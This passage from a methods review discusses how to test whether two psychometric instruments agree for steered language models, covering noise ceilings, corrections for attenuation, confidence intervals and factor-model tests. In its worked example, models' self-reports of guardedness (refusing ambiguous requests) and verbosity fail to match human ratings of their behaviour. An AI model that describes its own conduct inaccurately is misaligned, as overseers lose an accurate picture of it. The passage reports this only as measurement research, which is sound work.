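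The older and smaller models gave incompatible answers in the two formats. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, including those at $3,000 for a household with an income of $75,000. When asked for a maximum, it gave median answers of $575 to $1,650 for a household with a higher income. GPT-4o mini voted yes to $3,000 in 87 percent of draws but named maximums of $400 to $1,200.

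Random variation between runs can't explain a contradiction of 600 votes to none. A response bias might, because Alexander and Kling's prompt always listed "No" first. A model that leans toward "yes", or toward the last option, would accept any tax. Haiku also voted the same way on every cleanup, so its votes can't show whether the formats agree on which cleanup is worth more.

The open-ended answers were also unstable, rising by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o when the models could reason before naming a figure. Alexander and Kling treat this as a problem of reliability as much as of agreement. Under Messing's rule, letting the model reason first creates a different instrument, so the change would count as disagreement between instruments.

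The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted much more sensibly, and their support fell to almost nothing at $3,000. But only the four older models received the open-ended question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the formats still disagree for current models.

### Crossing the conditions for steered models

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) come closest to the design that steered models require. They prompted seven models to act as adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, worded each persona in three ways, and ran every combination about 50 times. Each model wrote about a workday and completed a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, and three language models rated the text on a matching observer scale. The persona explained 92.3 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5 percent in the ratings,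 while its wording explained less than 1 percent of either.

These figures look far better than Hung's, mainly because the personas were so far apart, with average questionnaire scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. The analysis also left out interactions, so a wording that raises one persona's score and lowers another's appears to have little effect. The prompt version that described symptoms with numerical ratings gave the moderate persona a lower score than the plain text version did (15.1 against 21.1), but gave the high persona a higher one (30.1 against 28.2). A six-point difference hardly matters between personas 28 points apart, but it could easily reverse the order of two moderate ones. Gringras found an even clearer interaction in tests of sycophancy, where one way of splitting a task among several model calls made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

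Context also affected the two instruments' scores differently. Over an 18-turn conversation, the high persona's observer ratings fell by 3.5 points between the first and last measurement, while its questionnaire score rose by 0.2. The instruments gave different results for models without a persona, which scored 14.7 on the questionnaire, not far below the moderate persona, but only 2.2 in the observer ratings.

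A study of value steering should therefore cross steering targets, instruments, several wordings of each instrument, and several preceding contexts, with repeated runs to show how much noise is left. Each instrument needs its own wordings, since a paraphrased questionnaire has no counterpart in a scenario test, but every target should receive all of them. Researchers should also use every instrument after every context. Otherwise they can't separate a target's reaction to a context from its reaction to an instrument. To support a claim about a value rather than one exact prompt, they also need several phrasings of each target's steering prompt.

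Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that crosses everything and using its components to plan the main study. Suppose a pilot finds a variance of 3 between targets, 1 for each of the targets' interactions with instrument, wording and context, and 2 for everything else. The researcher can afford 16 runs per target and instrument. If all 16 repeat one wording in one context, chosen separately for each instrument, the two instruments should correlate at

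3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2/16) = 0.49

With four wordings in each of four contexts, again chosen separately, the same number of runs gives

3 / (3 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/16) = 0.65

No number of wordings, contexts and runs could raise the correlation above 0.75, because the remaining gap is disagreement between the instruments.

When language models judge open-ended answers, the pilot should also include several judges. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average safety score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. These figures are for an average score rather than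 differences between models, so a study of steering would need to estimate its own.

The number of targets deserves at least as much attention as the number of wordings. In Kishore's simulation, four prompts were far too few to estimate how much prompts differ in overall severity, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. But the interaction between prompts and responses, which is what lowers a correlation, had an interval of only 0.041 to 0.068, because there were 120 responses. Steering targets are much easier to add than new models, so a researcher can use dozens of them, whereas Hung had five models.

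The usual analysis assumes that the error variance is the same everywhere, and Rast and Clayson warn that its coefficients can mislead when it isn't. In the ADHD experiment, questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 for the moderate persona and 1.51 for the low persona, so the moderate persona's variance was about seven times as large. Gently steered models may therefore be noisier and harder to tell apart than the models in a pilot with extreme targets. The pilot should use targets about as far apart as those in the main study.

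## Correcting for noise and testing for genuine disagreement

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates how well two instruments would agree without noise. But if the reliability estimates are poor, this correction can make a weak correlation look perfect, so a researcher first has to decide whether to apply it.

### How the correction breaks down

Li and Ni tried the standard correction on two scores of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. One score is the size of the classifier's error early in training, and the other is how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. For each of 100 image classes, they averaged both scores over two training runs and correlated the averages across about 500 images. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

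The problem lies in the denominator. Li and Ni estimate reliability as

*R* = 1 − (mean square within units) / (mean square between units)

For steering targets, the mean square within units measures how much one target's scores differ between configurations, and the mean square between units measures how much the targets' averages differ. When the true reliability is low, the two can be nearly equal by chance, which makes the reliability estimate close to zero or negative. Some estimates in the image data were as low as −0.06. Dividing by the square root of a tiny estimate gives a very large result, and a negative estimate has no real square root.

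Li and Ni used the same two training runs to estimate both the correlation and the reliabilities. They prove that the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true correlation) stays infinite even with separate runs. Suppose a reliability estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1. It is ten times as likely to fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.001 and 0.01, but the squared corrected correlation is about ten times as large in the lower range. Both ranges therefore add the same amount to the average, as does each successive range ten times smaller, and because there are infinitely many such ranges, the average is infinite.

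The probability of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as the number of units grows, so the infinite average is a problem only for small samples with low reliability.

Some researchers clip impossible values to 1, which removes the infinity but also turns large overestimates into reports of perfect agreement. In Li and Ni's simulation with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, the clipped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for no correction. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* also clips its corrected values and describes a milder form of the problem. Four of its personality scales had only two items each and alphas between 0.30 and 0.60, and dividing by these low figures raised the human correlations too much.

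### A rule for deciding when to correct

Li and Ni propose a rule that sometimes declines to correct:

1. Estimate the reliability of each instrument's averaged scores from the replicates.
2. Test whether each reliability is above zero, using an F-test at the 10 percent level. With 50 targets and three configurations, an estimate has to exceed about 0.26 to pass.
3. If either instrument fails, report the uncorrected correlation and say that the correction was declined.
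4. If both pass, replace each estimate with its upper confidence bound, a value that the true reliability exceeds only 10 percent of the time. An estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.64 with 50 targets and 0.55 with 500.
5. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut the result to the range from −1 to 1.

The bounds assume normally distributed noise of equal size for every unit. If a unit's noise is strongly related to its score, the rule computes a second bound by resampling the units and uses the larger of the two.

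Li and Ni simulated the rule with three replicates, a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for each three-replicate average:

| Units | Share of runs in which the rule declined | Mean squared error without correction | Mean squared error with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 75% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.048 |

The rule cuts the error by more than half with 500 units, but with 100 or fewer it usually returns the uncorrected correlation. Many steering experiments are that small. Kovač and colleagues used 50 or 60 characters, Okada and colleagues used 50 personas, and Zhang and colleagues used 75 to 100. Larger sets are feasible. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models play 816 real people, each described by 20 answers to a Big Five inventory.

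Adding configurations often solves the problem with fewer administrations than adding targets. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging over 12 configurations instead of three would raise the reliability from 0.20 to 0.50. With 50 targets, the rule would then decline in only about 4 percent of runs. This takes 600 administrations of each instrument, compared with 1,500 for 500 targets in three configurations.

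Because the rule divides by upper bounds, its result is usually too low. This helps prevent exaggerated agreement but makes the rule unsuitable for proving disagreement. When the true correlation in the simulation was 0.8, the rule's error was 0.42, barely better than the 0.43 without correction, while another method that Li and Ni tested had an error of 0.29. If the rule gives 0.85, the researcher can't conclude that the true correlation is below 1.

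Even a large sample doesn't remove all uncertainty. Li and Ni also corrected the correlation between their two difficulty scores across all 50,000 images, taking each score from a different training run, which raised it from 0.64 to 0.88. The standard correction gave values from 0.89 to 0.98, depending on which of four training runs they used for which purpose. A comparable study of steered models would have thousands of personas but only two wordings of each instrument.

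### A correction for 25 real models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a real example with unsteered models. Each model rated statements about its own behavior 30 times, and Contreras used 100 of the statements to build scales for five tendencies. These include guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests) and verbosity (length, as well as unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers). The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers for the same five tendencies.

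The self-reports hardly varied between runs, with reliabilities of at least 0.96. To find the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the halves across models, and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. The last column of the table gives the ends of the published 95 percent intervals divided by the ceiling.

| Tendency | Reliability of ratings | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Corrected interval |
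|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.31 to 0.67 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.99 to 0.42 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.63 to 0.21 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.47 to 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 | −0.32 to 1.26 |

Guardedness is the clearest case of disagreement. People distinguished models more reliably on guardedness than on any other tendency, and their ratings correlated 0.63 with those of three language-model judges. But the models' descriptions of their own guardedness did not match these ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

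The corrected correlation for verbosity is 0.71, with an interval that runs from a weak negative correlation to above 1. This is too wide to establish substantial agreement. Some relation probably exists, because self-reported verbosity also correlated positively with the ratings in 13 of the 20 individual prompts, but its strength is unknown. A reliability of 0.31 across 25 models would only just pass Li and Ni's test, even if each of the roughly 37 ratings per model counts as a replicate. The upper bound on that reliability is about 0.55, which would reduce the corrected correlation to 0.54.

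Contreras measured the reliability of the self-reports by rerunning the same wording, so the ceilings don't account for noise from wording. Correcting for that noise could change a moderate correlation a lot, but one near zero would stay small after any reasonable correction. For example, if reliability across wordings were only 0.50, the corrected correlation for verbosity would rise from 0.71 to 1.02, but the one for guardedness would only move from −0.18 to −0.25, with an upper limit of 0.29.

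The result for guardedness still depends on which behavior people rated. Over all 20 prompts the correlation was −0.14, but over the four prompts written to elicit caution it was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Models may describe their caution more accurately for requests that call for it, though four prompts are too few to tell.

Contreras also corrected a scoring mistake that no reliability estimate would have revealed. An earlier version of the analysis did not reverse-score some items, and the resulting guardedness score correlated −0.42 with the correct one. Such a score can be perfectly reproducible and still make two instruments appear to agree or disagree. Researchers should check the direction of every item before running any statistical test.

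### Intervals when the reliabilities are uncertain

The usual way to calculate an interval is to find one for the observed correlation and divide both ends by the ceiling. For *N* targets, the limits of the observed correlation are approximately

tanh(artanh(*r*) ± 1.96 / √(*N* − 3))

The function artanh stretches the scale so that the error is about the same size in both directions, and tanh converts the result back into a correlation. The corrected limits can exceed 1, which only means that the data are compatible with perfect agreement.

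This method treats the reliabilities as known exactly, although researchers nearly always estimate them from limited data. Moss simulated Hunter and Schmidt's confidence interval, a common one of this type, with samples of 50 to 400 and reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.81. The interval contained the true correlation 82 percent of the time on average, instead of the intended 95 percent. It did well with samples of 400 and very badly with samples below 200.

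Moss's own method finds every combination of true values for the observed correlation and the two reliabilities that is jointly plausible given the data, then computes the corrected correlation for each combination. The interval contains all of these corrected correlations. The method is conservative, and with the version Moss recommends for small samples, the interval contained the true value about 99 percent of the time.

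Allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities can change whether the instruments seem to disagree. In one of Moss's examples, two measures with reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 correlate 0.20 in a sample of 100, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.40. If the reliabilities were known, the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.77, and we could rule out perfect agreement. Allowing for their uncertainty widens the interval to between −0.16 and 1.00, which includes perfect agreement.

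The reliabilities can come from a different sample than the correlation. Moss also discusses a correlation of 0.52 among 85 people, using reliabilities that other researchers had estimated in samples of 2,028 and 711. Moss's interval, 0.33 to 0.90, is only moderately wider than the standard one, 0.46 to 0.86. A researcher could measure a questionnaire's reliability on a large set of steering targets and give the more expensive scenario test to fewer of them. Both sets would need the same spread of true scores, since reliability depends on it.

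### Four tests for disagreement

Suppose a portrait questionnaire has a reliability of 0.50 in one configuration and a scenario test has a reliability of 0.60. Without noise, their tradition scores would correlate 0.66, so the instruments partly disagree. A researcher who doesn't know this gives each instrument once and observes a correlation of about 0.36. The researcher can test in four ways whether noise alone could explain a correlation this low.

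**Comparison with parallel forms.** A parallel form is a second version of an instrument that should measure the same thing equally well, such as a rewording. If noise were the only reason the two instruments disagreed, their correlation should reach 0.55, the ceiling set by the correlations between each instrument's parallel forms, but the observed correlation is clearly lower, at 0.36.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) illustrates the preparatory step with 100 human respondents. It split a 57-item value questionnaire into three blocks and checked whether they were interchangeable. For the four broad value dimensions, the reliability of a single block was between 0.66 and 0.84, and the averages of any two blocks differed by at most 0.37 scale points. A second questionnaire that correlated about 0.70 with one block could therefore agree with it as well as another block does. Everyone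 answered all three blocks in one sitting, so these figures don't include how people's answers vary from day to day.

The comparison is misleading if the forms are too similar or too different. Two forms with only forward-keyed items share a response bias and correlate too highly, which can make a valid second instrument seem to disagree. If one form covered only following customs and the other only modesty, they would correlate too weakly, which could hide real disagreement between the instruments.

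If the whole interval for the corrected correlation lies below 1, noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the correlation and 1. Errors shared by both instruments can still hide disagreement, and reliability estimates that omit noise from prompt wording can exaggerate it.

The targets must also be independent. Five paraphrases of each of 20 personas provide less information than 100 personas, so treating them as 100 targets makes the interval too narrow. The 25 models in Contreras came from only 17 developers, which raises a similar problem. Leaving out each developer in turn did not change the sign of any correlation of at least 0.20.

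A factor model explains the correlations between scores by a few unobserved variables. With at least two configurations of each instrument, a researcher can fit two such models. The first gives each instrument its own variable and estimates the correlation between these variables. The second fixes that correlation at 1, so that a single variable underlies both instruments. In our example, a single variable that reproduced the correlations of 0.50 and 0.60 within the instruments would predict a correlation of 0.55 between them, which is a bad fit to the observed 0.36.

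*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) compares models in this way for practical and emotional dependence on chatbots. Its subjects are people, and both subscales belong to one questionnaire. The two variables correlated at about 0.57, and the model with both had a much lower AIC (13,974 against 14,460). AIC measures fit with a penalty for additional parameters, and lower values are better.

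This comparison is informative only if the model with the free correlation fits reasonably well and there are a fair number of targets. If both configurations of the questionnaire have the same answer order, the estimate of what the questionnaire measures may include the shared order effect, which can produce apparent disagreement. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the standard significance test rejects a correlation of 1 somewhat too rarely.

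Contreras used a related test that needs three measures but no reliability estimates. If one underlying tendency produced the self-reports, the human ratings and the judges' ratings, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations. For responsiveness, those other two correlations were 0.53 and 0.59, so self-reports and human ratings should have correlated at least 0.3, but they correlated only 0.18. However, the interval for the shortfall included zero, so 25 models were too few to rule out a single underlying tendency.

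Averaging over more configurations should bring the correlation between the instruments close to 1 if noise is the only problem, but the correlation should level off at a lower value if the instruments genuinely disagree.

| Configurations per instrument | Expected correlation if only noise separates them | Expected correlation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
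| 4 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

A researcher who already has ten configurations can calculate the whole curve from random subsets of them. Rerunning a single wording would be misleading, because the resulting curve levels off early even when the instruments agree.

Liu and colleagues ran this test in reverse by adding noise. Their models exaggerated the correlations between psychological traits. For Gemini 2.5, the correlations among the predicted scales were 1.41 times as strong as in the human data. They argue that this happens because the models leave out the noise in human answers. Adding random noise to a model's predictions reduced the exaggeration from 1.55 to 1.12.

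However, noise can weaken any correlation, including one that is too high for other reasons. The average alpha was 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for people. If the true correlations were the same, the models' measured correlations should be only 0.87 / 0.75 = 1.16 times as strong as people's, and even noise-free answers from the models would raise that ratio only to 1.33. Unless alpha greatly overstates the reliability of the human answers, the traits are also more closely related in the models than in people.

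Researchers can check each of the four tests on data where the right answer is known. Li and Ni compared models with themselves on two halves of the same set of prompts, so any winner was false. Their method produced a false winner in 3.6 percent of the comparisons, compared with 18.7 percent for a method that pooled prompts with and without solved examples. Researchers can likewise treat two sets of wordings of one questionnaire as different instruments. If a test often shows disagreement between them, it is unreliable. They can also simulate data in which both instruments measure the same thing, as Hung did.

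### Three verdicts

An interval that includes 1 doesn't prove agreement, because a very small study would produce such an interval even if the instruments disagreed. The researcher should decide before looking at the data how high the corrected correlation must be to count as agreement. The table applies a minimum of 0.80 to three invented studies, all with single-configuration reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60. The noise-free correlation is 0.66 in the small and large studies. In the matched study, the two instruments measure the same thing.

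| | Small study | Large study | Matched study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering targets | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Configurations per instrument | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ceiling | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Observed correlation | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Interval, reliabilities known | 0.00 to 1.16 | 0.48 to 0.81 | 0.91 to 1.07 |
| Interval by Moss's method | −0.30 to 1 | 0.39 to 0.88 | 0.86 to 1 |
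| Verdict | Cannot tell | Disagree | Agree within noise |

The small and large studies have the same corrected correlation, but only the large one supports a conclusion. Intervals from Moss's method, which assume that each study estimated the reliabilities from its own targets, are wider but do not change this result here.

The instruments agree within noise if the whole interval lies above the minimum. The researcher should report the minimum, the lower limit of the interval, and how the study kept the two instruments' errors independent, for example by using separate conversations. The researcher should also include a trait-by-method comparison, because two instruments that correlate just as highly on unrelated values may only share a bias. With a very large sample, the whole interval could lie above the minimum but below 1, which would mean that the instruments agree well enough for the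 chosen purpose but don't measure exactly the same thing.

The instruments disagree if the interval lies entirely below 1 and extends below the minimum. The interval's upper limit is the most important figure. In the large study it is 0.81 or 0.88, depending on the method, so the instruments differ, but perhaps not by much. The researcher should also list the sources of noise that the reliabilities cover, show how the correlation changed as configurations were added, and confirm the scoring direction of the items. A plot of the targets' scores is also useful, since one or two unusual targets can cause most of the disagreement.

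If the interval includes both 1 and values below the minimum, the researcher cannot tell whether the instruments genuinely disagree. The researcher should then report the uncorrected correlation, both reliabilities and the interval, without describing the instruments as consistent or inconsistent. Similarly, when Li and Ni's method does not identify a winner between models, they do not treat this as evidence of a tie.

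The researcher can also calculate how many targets a study needs to show that the true correlation is below 1. If the true correlation is 0.66 and the reliabilities are known, a study with one configuration per instrument needs about 144 targets for an 80 percent chance of excluding 1. With four configurations per instrument, it needs only about 28 targets, and fewer administrations in total (112 of each instrument instead of 144). Both target counts should be higher if the study has to estimate the reliabilities from its own data.
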